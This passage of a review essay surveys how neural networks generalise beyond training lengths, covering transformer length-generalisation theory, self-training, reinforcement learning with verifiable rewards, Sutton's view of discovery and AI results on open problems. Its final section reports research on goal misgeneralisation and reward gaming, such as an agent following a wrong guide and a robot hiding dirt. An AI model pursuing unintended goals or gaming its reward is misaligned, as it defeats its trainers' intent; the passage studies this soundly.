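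"Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy" reports on 20,910 models trained on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols, then tested on sequences of 41 to 500. The models included recurrent networks (RNNs), which carry forward a summary of fixed size as they read; LSTMs, which are RNNs that are better at counting; RNNs with an added stack or tape; and transformers. A type of network passed a task if its best training run got at least 90 per cent of the output symbols right in testing. The table shows how many tasks each type passed.

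| Network | Regular (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| RNN with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| RNN with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks are clear counterexamples to the sceptic's first premise. Training on strings of at most 40 bits determined their answers for strings of 500, because they apply the same weights at every step. Delétang and colleagues found that the internal states of an RNN trained on parity formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far (odd or even) and the last bit read. Gradient descent had found a working method for computing parity, though it also tracked the last bit, which was unnecessary. The second premise has more support, since the memory built into a network largely determined which tasks it could extend to longer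 strings.

The transformers scored 52 per cent on parity, where guessing would score 50. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding position and reported the best result. More training data did not help. When a transformer had to reverse strings, its first-layer activations at length 150 looked nothing like those at length 40, which fits the explanation that transformers fail on longer inputs because the positions are unfamiliar. Unlike a language model, these transformers could not read their earlier output while producing an answer.

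### Fine-tuning, prompting and scratchpads

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), Anil, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained versions of Google's LaMDA, with 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to compute the parity of strings of 10 to 21 bits. All four did well at those lengths but much worse on longer strings, and model size made little difference. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) also cites growing evidence that neither model size nor the number of examples is the deciding factor in generalising to longer inputs.

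Untrained positions can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of ones varied, from 10 to 20 in training. The model was always right within that range and no better than guessing outside it, even though no position was new. Anil and colleagues infer that it had learned to count the ones in parallel and attach an answer to each count. Learning the answer for 19 ones would not help such a model with 23. They also found that models with about the same loss on familiar lengths could differ greatly on longer problems, depending on the learning rate and batch size. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on longer problems, whereas in the image tests it predicted accuracy under a shift.

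A scratchpad, or written chain of thought, can turn one long computation into many short ones. For parity, the model can write the running result after each bit, so that 1101 gives 1, 0, 0, 1. Yet models fine-tuned with scratchpads failed in much the same way. On strings longer than those in training, they made mistakes even in the first few steps, which were no different from steps they had practised. Padding the short strings to equalise lengths and positions helped only partly.

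Prompting worked better. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a story about people who do or don't flip a coin, and gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA a few short worked examples in its prompt. Without fine-tuning, the model followed the same pattern for up to 20 flips and was right far more often than chance. When they also fine-tuned it on such prompts, its error rate per step stayed roughly constant as the scratchpad grew, so its accuracy declined gradually, as expected of a model that has the right procedure. But 20 flips were long only compared with the examples in the prompt. LaMDA's pretraining text probably contained many longer lists of steps, so the result resembles the inner-loop generalisation of Lake and Baroni's network and doesn't show that the model went beyond its pretraining data.

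### Programs that a transformer can represent

On some tasks, transformers can solve longer problems than those in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks. The method uses a small programming language, RASP-L, in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program may compare two positions or move to a neighbouring one, but may not do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

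They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy will probably generalise to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program must describe the solution, and the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on that data. Their reasoning is that training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data. This preference for simplicity is like the one in Solomonoff induction, but with a measure of simplicity suited to transformers.

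Counting meets the conditions. The prompt contains two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the model has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program can do this by checking whether the last number written matches the end point and adding one if it doesn't. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100. Transformers trained on sequences of a single length failed to generalise, as the third condition predicts. The success is a narrow kind of generalisation, because the start and end points ranged from 0 to 155 throughout training. Training had therefore covered every step, such as going from 93 to 94, and the model only had to repeat such steps more often. Zhou and colleagues had also placed the training problems at varying positions in a longer text, so that every position embedding was trained.

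Parity does not meet the conditions. The natural method takes one step per bit, so it needs a loop. The alternative is to add up all the bits at once and check whether the total is odd, but a sum learned on short strings may not work for larger totals. In the experiments, accuracy was no better than chance on strings only five symbols longer than those in training.

Another of their experiments bears on Marcus's argument. A transformer was trained to determine whether 20 bits were all ones, using strings whose last five bits were always ones. It was right every time on test strings in which one of those five was zero, although the minimum-degree bias would have led it to ignore them. A RASP-L program can search the whole input for a zero in one line, but would need more to leave out the last five positions. Ordinary fully connected networks did not behave this way. A transformer can therefore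 learn something about an input that never varied in training.

One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, since a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations together before it finds a useful one.

### What the formal version proves

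*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with a precisely defined language, C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition. It can also add, subtract and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". An extended version can look at nearby positions and at periodic ones, such as every second position. For example, a program can check whether a string contains "ab" by counting the b's that come straight after an a and testing whether the count is at least one.

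Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each length $n$, it considers transformers that can read up to $n$ symbols and agree with the true function $f$ on every input of up to half that length. Among these it picks one, $T_n$, that is as simple as possible or very nearly so. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If $f$ has a C-RASP program, there is a length $N_0$ such that

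$$T_n(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ of length at most } n, \text{ whenever } n > N_0$$

The proof works by elimination. If $f$ has a program, the limit on complexity leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each incorrect one gives a wrong answer at some input length, so once the training inputs are long enough to reveal an error in each, only correct algorithms remain. With a preference for simple solutions, short examples can therefore determine the answers to longer ones, which examples alone cannot do.

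Parity has no C-RASP program, even in the extended version. An extended program can check whether a string made only of a's has an even length by testing whether the last position is even, but no such test can determine whether the number of ones scattered among zeros is even. Huang and colleagues also prove that C-RASP programs cannot copy arbitrary strings or add $n$-digit numbers. In the transformers covered by the theorem, the amount of information that the second half of an input can use about the first half grows only logarithmically with the input's length, whereas copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000.

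A transformer can still represent such tasks up to a fixed length. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), handling longer inputs requires a larger model or larger weights, so training that favours simple solutions will tend to find one that works only for short inputs.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. The transformers generalised on the 13 regular languages that had C-RASP programs and failed on the 4 that did not. The test was slightly generous, because the researchers chose the training settings using performance on lengths up to 100. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) has since given a fast procedure for deciding whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program, and its experiments again matched the predictions.

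The theorem assumes that training fits every short input perfectly and searches for the simplest solution, but SGD guarantees neither. The theorem also doesn't give the value of $N_0$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but reports a proof that no general procedure can compute how long the training inputs must be. Limiting numerical precision makes the problem easier. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on every input up to a certain length agree at all lengths.

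### Remedies that change the problem or the network

Rocha and colleagues credit successful extrapolation to designers who built in the right structure, and several remedies for length fit this description.

One way to help networks add longer numbers is to have them write the answer from right to left, so that each carry depends only on the column just finished. Zhou and colleagues combined this with index hints, letters that label matching digits, so that 54 + 37 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 and the answer is b1a9. The network can then find a digit's partner by its label instead of its distance. Most of their models trained on more than 40 digits were perfect on 50-digit sums, even with the longest possible carries. For parity, they used labels and a scratchpad that recorded the running result. Some models trained on up to 30 bits were perfect on 50 bits, as were all those trained on up to 40. But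 a badly chosen scratchpad can reduce accuracy, and one made transformers worse at finding the most frequent symbol in a list.

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses position embeddings, called Abacus, that depend on a digit's place within its own number. Numbers are written units first, so digits in the same column share an embedding. During training, the count of places starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so even 20-digit numbers train the embeddings for about 120 places. Models trained on at most 20 digits reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit sums and could add 120-digit numbers, six times the training length, compared with a previous best of two and a half times. As McLeish and colleagues acknowledge, the scheme doesn't extend the embeddings beyond the places it has trained. It trains the embeddings needed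 for longer numbers and aligns the columns, but the network still has to learn addition with carries and apply it to more columns than it has ever seen at once.

Another approach is the looped transformer, which passes its data through the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lets the number of passes depend on the length of the problem. Training gives the network the final answer and the number of steps, but not the intermediate results. McLeish and colleagues found that adding loops and feeding a copy of the input to every layer raised accuracy on longer sums from 92.9 to 99.1 per cent. However, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states that large increases in length remain hard to achieve reliably, even with carefully tuned position encodings.

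### Training on the model's own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) did not change the transformer's design. Their method relies on a model often being able to solve problems slightly longer than those in training. They first trained a small transformer, with 14 million parameters and no position embeddings, on sums of up to 16 digits with correct answers. The model then answered 50,000 sums with 17 digits, and they trained it further on its own answers along with the original data. Each later round added one digit.

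This can go badly wrong, because mistakes in one round become training data for the next. For harder tasks, Lee and colleagues therefore filtered the answers without checking whether they were correct. One filter discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the batch, since wrong answers often left out digits or steps. Another kept only answers on which several separately trained models agreed. When five models multiplied 5-digit numbers by 6-digit numbers, they were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of them were right 93.3 per cent of the time.

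| Task | Correct answers supplied up to | Success up to | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, units first | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying a string | 10 symbols | 120 symbols | None |
| Addition, usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits | Length and agreement |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | Agreement |

Without filters, the last three tasks broke down. Accuracy on 6-by-6 multiplication, for instance, was only 13.7 per cent after seven rounds.

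The final adding model had already trained on sums nearly 100 digits long, so it did not jump from 16 digits to 100. But it was given correct answers only for sums of at most 16 digits, and it produced the rest itself by extrapolating one digit at a time beyond its latest training data. The researchers contributed the longer questions, the order of difficulty, the filters and, in the easier version of addition, the reversed digits. This is much less than the rule itself, so Rocha and colleagues' description fits this method poorly. C-RASP didn't predict these successes in addition and copying either, but its theorem doesn't rule them out, because the theorem guarantees success on some tasks without guaranteeing failure on the rest.

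The result also limits what follows from the sceptic's first premise. Even if training examples constrain a network only slightly beyond their own length, repeated training can turn many small extensions into a large one, provided errors don't build up faster than the filters remove them.

### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested large reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, jumping checkers, river crossings and stacks of blocks. It compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which the paper attributes to the same fundamental limits.

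However, the size of a puzzle is a misleading measure of how long its solution is. The Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, as *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) shows, while jumping checkers takes only $(N+1)^2 - 1$. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time. It will then solve the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks (255 moves) 77 per cent of the time, with 10 disks (1,023 moves) 36 per cent, and with 12 disks (4,095 moves) 2 per cent. Plotted against the number of disks, the model's success rate looks like it suddenly collapses, although its accuracy on each move hasn't changed.

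*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objects that the study confused reasoning with the ability to write out long answers. With 15 disks the solution has 32,767 moves, which at ten tokens a move is more than any of the tested models could write in one answer. With 10 disks it would need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain a failure there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the models wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them, whereas an answer that hit a limit would have been as long as the limit allowed. The Comment takes the shorter answers as a sign that the models had some awareness of their limits, but models that gave up for other reasons would also have written less.

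Both replies point out that some of the puzzles had no solution. With a boat that holds three people, for example, the river-crossing puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, so we can learn nothing about a model from its score of zero on six pairs. This objection is decisive for the unsolvable puzzles, but it doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which has a solution for any number of disks.

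The study is also weaker evidence about length generalisation than the experiments on small transformers, because outsiders don't know how long the puzzle solutions in the models' training data were. The models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, so its results don't show at what puzzle size, if any, the models of late 2026 fail. The Comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi at every size, so a model that writes them correctly has produced a rule that works at any length. But that program appears in many textbooks, and the computer running it, not the model, does the repetition that a test of length is meant to measure.

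## Reinforcement learning, search and new discoveries

Lee and colleagues' small transformer learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on its own answers, although nothing checked whether they were right. Developers of large language models add a checker to a similar loop, in a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The program might compare the final answer with a known one, run code on test cases, or verify a formal proof.

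Ordinary training uses examples that people fix in advance. In reinforcement learning (RL), people fix only the problems and the model generates the attempted solutions it trains on, so the distribution of training text changes as the model changes. The model can therefore train on solutions that no person has written.

The checker also weakens the sceptic's second premise, that the task has no influence on what a network does away from its examples. The checker can score any attempt, however little it resembles human writing, so the task influences the network's behaviour on whatever kinds of attempt it makes. But once the network has trained on those attempts, they are part of its training data, and later success on similar problems isn't generalisation beyond that data. It is still disputed how far the attempts can move from the text the network first learned from.

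### How a lucky attempt becomes a habit

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers problem $x$ with the attempt $y$, and let $r(y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if not. Training raises the average reward $J$ by following its gradient:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\big], \qquad \nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

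In this basic form, every accepted attempt moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more probable, and a rejected attempt contributes nothing. The model therefore has to stumble on a correct solution before training can reinforce it. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, which researchers call pass@$k$, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

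A solution with a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt turns up in about 63 per cent of sets of 100 attempts, while one with a one-in-a-million chance turns up in about 0.01 per cent. Developers often take only eight attempts per problem in each round, which reduces the more likely solution's chance of appearing to about 8 per cent.

A common method called GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem. If every attempt fails, all of them score as average, so the problem has no effect on the weights. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof by Davis and Recht that a family of such methods can't make progress if the base model (the model before RL) never produces a correct answer.

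In practice, "never" means "too rarely to appear in any feasible number of attempts". A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so a correct solution is almost always in the support of its output, as the 400-kilometre trip was at one in a billion. Training on easier problems can also help with harder ones. If practice on short proofs raises the probability of a long one from one in a million to one in a hundred, training can reinforce the long one directly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum as a way past the base model's limits.

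### Search leaves the weights alone

The same formula describes search at the time of use. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at each problem, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and a checker picks out any that succeed. The system will solve 63 per cent of the problems. This search doesn't change the model's weights, so the same problem will take another 100 attempts next time. RL can make the rare success frequent, so that the search is no longer necessary.

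Search makes it harder to tell whether a model has generalised, because a good checker can make up for a poor generator. A program that tested random strings with a proof checker would eventually find every short proof, but this would not count as generalisation. When a system solves a new problem by search, the model's contribution is only to make the solution likely enough to find.

### Sharpening the base model

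In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@$k$ to separate these two contributions. If RL teaches a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should beat its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts. If RL only makes the model choose its best solutions more often, the advantage should vanish as the number of attempts grows.

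One study compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

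The researchers also tracked a 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
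| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model became far more reliable, but the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. After step 150, it improved mostly on the problems it was training on. On an easier collection, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by a point at first and then fell below its starting level.

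The base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

The base model may have guessed some of its correct answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the 12 questions that were easiest to guess and read the reasoning behind the model's rare correct answers to the rest. In five of the six clear cases, the base model had produced at least one correct chain of reasoning.

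They may have judged the reasoning generously. One of the two solutions they print as examples of the base model's correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but a strict marker wouldn't count the chain as correct. The programming results show the same pattern and are more reliable evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

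RL has taken other systems far beyond their starting point. AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge of Go strategy and reached superhuman play. Yue and colleagues think language models differ because there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in a game, so RL needs a pretrained model to produce any successes. The model's attempts then stay close to what it already tends to write, since most departures are nonsense and earn no reward.

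The network itself could do more. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Those solutions gave it examples that its own attempts would rarely or never have produced.

Two later studies also favour sharpening, on thinner evidence. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and its coverage over 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They attribute the gains to better use of existing knowledge, which fits the high starting coverage but doesn't explain why coverage rose. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its result "decisive", but the experiment was small, with one 14-billion-parameter model and a cost of about three dollars. The model gained 2.1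 points on the first attempt and fell behind its base model over 64 attempts.

### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but dispute what follows from it. The value of a small increase in $p$, measured by pass@$k$, is the derivative

$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1 - (1-p)^k\Big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

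For a problem that the model solves once in eight attempts, pass@256 is 1 to fourteen decimal places, and this derivative is practically zero. More training on the problem can't increase coverage, but it concentrates the model on fewer ways of solving things, which can make it fail on other problems. Since standard training is mostly on problems with at least one success, a fall in coverage could hide real gains.

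Chen and colleagues looked for such gains by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 competition problems. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at each of 265 problems from three other collections. After two passes through the training data, the trained model solved 70 of those problems at least once.

Most of these gains are weak evidence of new abilities. In 43 of the 70 cases, the model succeeded only once in 256 attempts. If training hadn't changed its ability, a single success in 512 attempts, half by the base model and half by the trained one, would fall in the trained model's half 50 per cent of the time. Five successes would all fall there only 3 per cent of the time, and just three problems reached five. By the end of training, the model had gained 38 problems and lost 152 that the base model could solve. Three of the gains went from no successes to at least five,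 and 32 of the losses went from at least five to none. Chance alone would make those two numbers about equal, so the evidence that RL took abilities away is much stronger than the evidence that it added any.

In their second experiment, they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Coverage over 256 attempts then rose above the base model's on the harder collections. The model can learn from these problems because their version of RL gives rejected attempts a reward of $-1$ instead of 0. Making wrong solutions less likely makes everything else more likely, including correct solutions that the model has not yet produced. So the model can learn something from a problem even when every attempt fails, though it learns only which attempts were wrong.

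However, eight failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem. Chen and colleagues calculate that a model with a 99 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts still has an 87 per cent chance of failing eight times out of eight. Their improved method, which concentrates training on problems with few successes, matched or beat the base model's coverage on all four test collections. Its largest gain, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, amounted to three more problems solved in a 30-problem competition, and was measured in a single training run.

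Earlier training may also affect what RL can do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to a partly pretrained model. RL only sharpened the model if it had first trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but when RL came first, the success rate rose for both one attempt and 32. The paper suggests that a model that has already read the solutions has less left to discover. Thirty-two attempts is a weak test of discovery, though, because a solution that the model produces with a probability of 0.01 will be missing from 72 per cent of sets of 32 attempts.

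Some researchers expect longer training on unfamiliar tasks to push models beyond the abilities of their base models, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. Longer training had the opposite effect in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which kept using the same problems. Going from 5 passes to 20 lowered coverage on two harder collections by 4.6 points, although it raised first-attempt accuracy by 0.4 points.

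### New solutions from familiar steps

The contrast between sharpening and new ability is less clear for problems with many steps. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, and 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the problem 12 per cent of the time. Measured by pass@256, this is a new ability, even though the model could already do every step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues in a similar way that RL creates new abilities, because the complete solutions were absent from the base model.

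*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on made-up functions that transform strings, so that web text could not contain the answers. For example, $f$ might reverse a string and $g$ might write it twice, so that $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is cbacba. The researchers first taught a model the separate functions by ordinary training, then used RL on problems that combined them. The model learned to handle new combinations, including chains longer than any in its RL problems. It also became better at combining skills in a different task where it had learned them only separately. Training the model to predict the next word of the same data produced none of these results.

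RL on the separate functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. Yuan and colleagues also argue that Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well when given many attempts, where RL can add little.

The sceptic can reply that a large model's pretraining text contains many examples of doing one thing after another. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this difficulty in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by creating the pretraining data themselves. They pretrained a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then applied RL with a reward only for the final answer. The model learned to solve held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts helped only at first. This is the clearest evidence for new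 ability, although RL still had the pretrained model's rare successes to start from, and all the problems used the same simple rules.

Other experiments found no such gain. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of sub-problems in finite-field arithmetic, which resembles arithmetic on a clock. If a model had first seen worked examples with two parts, RL extended its skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, RL on the longer chains achieved nothing, even though the model could do each part. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. This may be because they began with chains of two, where a model is more likely to succeed by luck than on chains of three to five.

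The choice of training problems also affects generalisation. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on separate skills often improved those skills but didn't reliably carry over to tasks that combined them, while RL on the combined tasks improved both the separate skills and their combination. In *OMEGA* (2025), models likewise often scored above 69 per cent on the mathematical skills they practised but failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that required a strategy other than the one practised, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reported better results on unseen combinations when RL followed training on worked examples.

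The experiments suggest that RL can extend a model's range when the training problems require the new combination and the model occasionally solves them. This resembles Lake and Baroni's meta-learning, where a network learned to combine words because its training tasks rewarded it for doing so. The sceptic's first premise matters less here than in ordinary training, because each success can bring slightly harder problems within reach. But much of the extension depends on people choosing problems of the right difficulty, and *OMEGA*'s results give little reason to expect new strategies to appear without that.

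### Sutton's argument about novelty

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that systems trained only to imitate can't make discoveries because they can't judge their own new outputs. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his reasoning. A generative model learns to produce outputs like its examples, so when an output is good, its quality usually comes from the examples. The model also produces outputs that go beyond them, but it has no way to pick out the good ones and keep them.

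In his account, discovery takes three steps: producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He finds the same steps in evolution and in science. Generative models produce variations, but the main step they lack is evaluating them.

Sutton makes an exception for systems that include evaluation. The evaluation can come from people choosing the best of several images, or from a won game, a verified proof or a program that runs. He credits AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code with true discovery. His criticism therefore applies to imitation-trained models used on their own, and not to RLVR or search with a checker.

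AlphaFold, which is also on his list, fits the argument badly. It predicts the shapes of proteins, and it learned mainly from structures that laboratories had worked out. It doesn't test its predictions against the real molecules. It estimates its own confidence, but it learned to do that from data as well. If AlphaFold makes true discoveries, then a network can produce new and good results without an outside check on each one.

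Networks trained on examples can also do part of the evaluation themselves. In Lee and colleagues' multiplication experiment, answers shared by most of the models were right far more often than a typical model's own answers. Sutton could fairly say that filtering by agreement added evaluation to the system, but the filter needed no outside check or knowledge of multiplication. The models' own outputs were enough to identify most of the correct new answers.

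Another difficulty for Sutton's argument is that some networks need no selection. The recurrent networks that learned parity from short strings were right about much longer ones on the first attempt. His argument is stronger for open-ended problems, where most variations fail and much of the task is recognising the exceptions. This agrees with the evidence on RL that a rare success improves a model only if something identifies it as a success. Few fields have a checker as reliable and easy to run as those in games, programming and formal mathematics, and it is still unknown how far such systems can go without one.

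### Unfamiliar games

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules a player has to work out by acting and watching what happens, rose steeply between spring and September 2026. The rise is one of the best-known recent results on unfamiliar tasks. Chollet had said in advance that such a rise would be real progress, so he can't dismiss it by redefining "near" afterwards.

The cause of the rise is less clear. The model earned its score by acting, seeing the consequences and revising its plan, so the game itself supplied some of the evaluation Sutton describes. If Marcus is right that the model's symbolic descriptions of each game explain its success, the model works out much of its solution while it plays, with its weights unchanged, and the result is better evidence of how well it searches than of what it could do in a single step.

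The training data may also have become more like the test. Once a new kind of puzzle is public, developers can generate thousands of similar games, let a model play them and reward it for winning. A test game would then be new only as another example of a familiar kind, like each of Lake and Baroni's invented languages. Developers haven't disclosed their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. The rise in scores is good evidence that current methods can produce systems that cope with games like these, but it doesn't show much about how far any one model went beyond its training.

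Other test results are less favourable. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues designed a test of how well models find short descriptions of data and predict what comes next. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), an interview from June, he says newer models do worse than their predecessors. He thinks developers are tuning models for tests based on human abilities. The interview predates the September ARC-AGI-3 score, so his result doesn't cover the model that achieved it.

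### Open problems in mathematics

The training data at least can't contain the solution to an unsolved problem. Nautilus reports that Liam Price, an amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, a roughly 60-year-old question about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model supplied the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it. The magazine describes this as one of many decades-old problems that language models had solved in recent months.

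The proof may only have combined known steps, but so do most human proofs, and the difficulty lies in finding the right combination among an enormous number of wrong ones. If no training text had put those steps together, the proof was outside the joint support in the sense used for compositional generalisation. If every new combination of known steps counts as "near" the training data, then so does much of published mathematics.

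The number of failures matters more for judging the model. If a thousand people each make a hundred attempts at an open problem, and each attempt has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will solve it. News reports would describe only the successful attempt. The model would be far more likely than random writing to produce the proof, but it couldn't solve such problems reliably. A fairer test would fix the list of problems and the number of attempts beforehand and report every failure.

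People also did part of the work. Someone chose the problem, and experts judged the argument correct, which supplied the evaluation that Sutton says a generative model lacks. Zenil adds that the systems behind these results are "no longer LLMs on their own", because developers connect them to symbolic tools. If so, a solved problem shows what the combined system can do, but does not directly measure how well the network inside it generalises.

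A formal proof checker could establish that the proof is correct without relying on the experts' judgement, but it couldn't show how different the proof is from ChatGPT's training data, which outsiders can't search.

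## Unintended generalisation of goals and behaviour

A network given unfamiliar inputs may stop working, like the transformers that couldn't reverse longer strings. It may also keep its skills but use them for something its trainers didn't intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this second failure goal misgeneralisation.

### Skill without the intended goal

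*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that failed in both ways. It was trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary loss of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it followed the bot and scored worse than if it had done nothing, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

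This is different from a wrongly specified reward. If trainers reward a cleaning robot for leaving no visible dirt, it may sweep the dirt under a rug and receive the full reward. The sphere agent's reward was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly on it.

The word "goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Langosco and colleagues make the idea precise by comparing two explanations of the route $\tau$ that a system takes:

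$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

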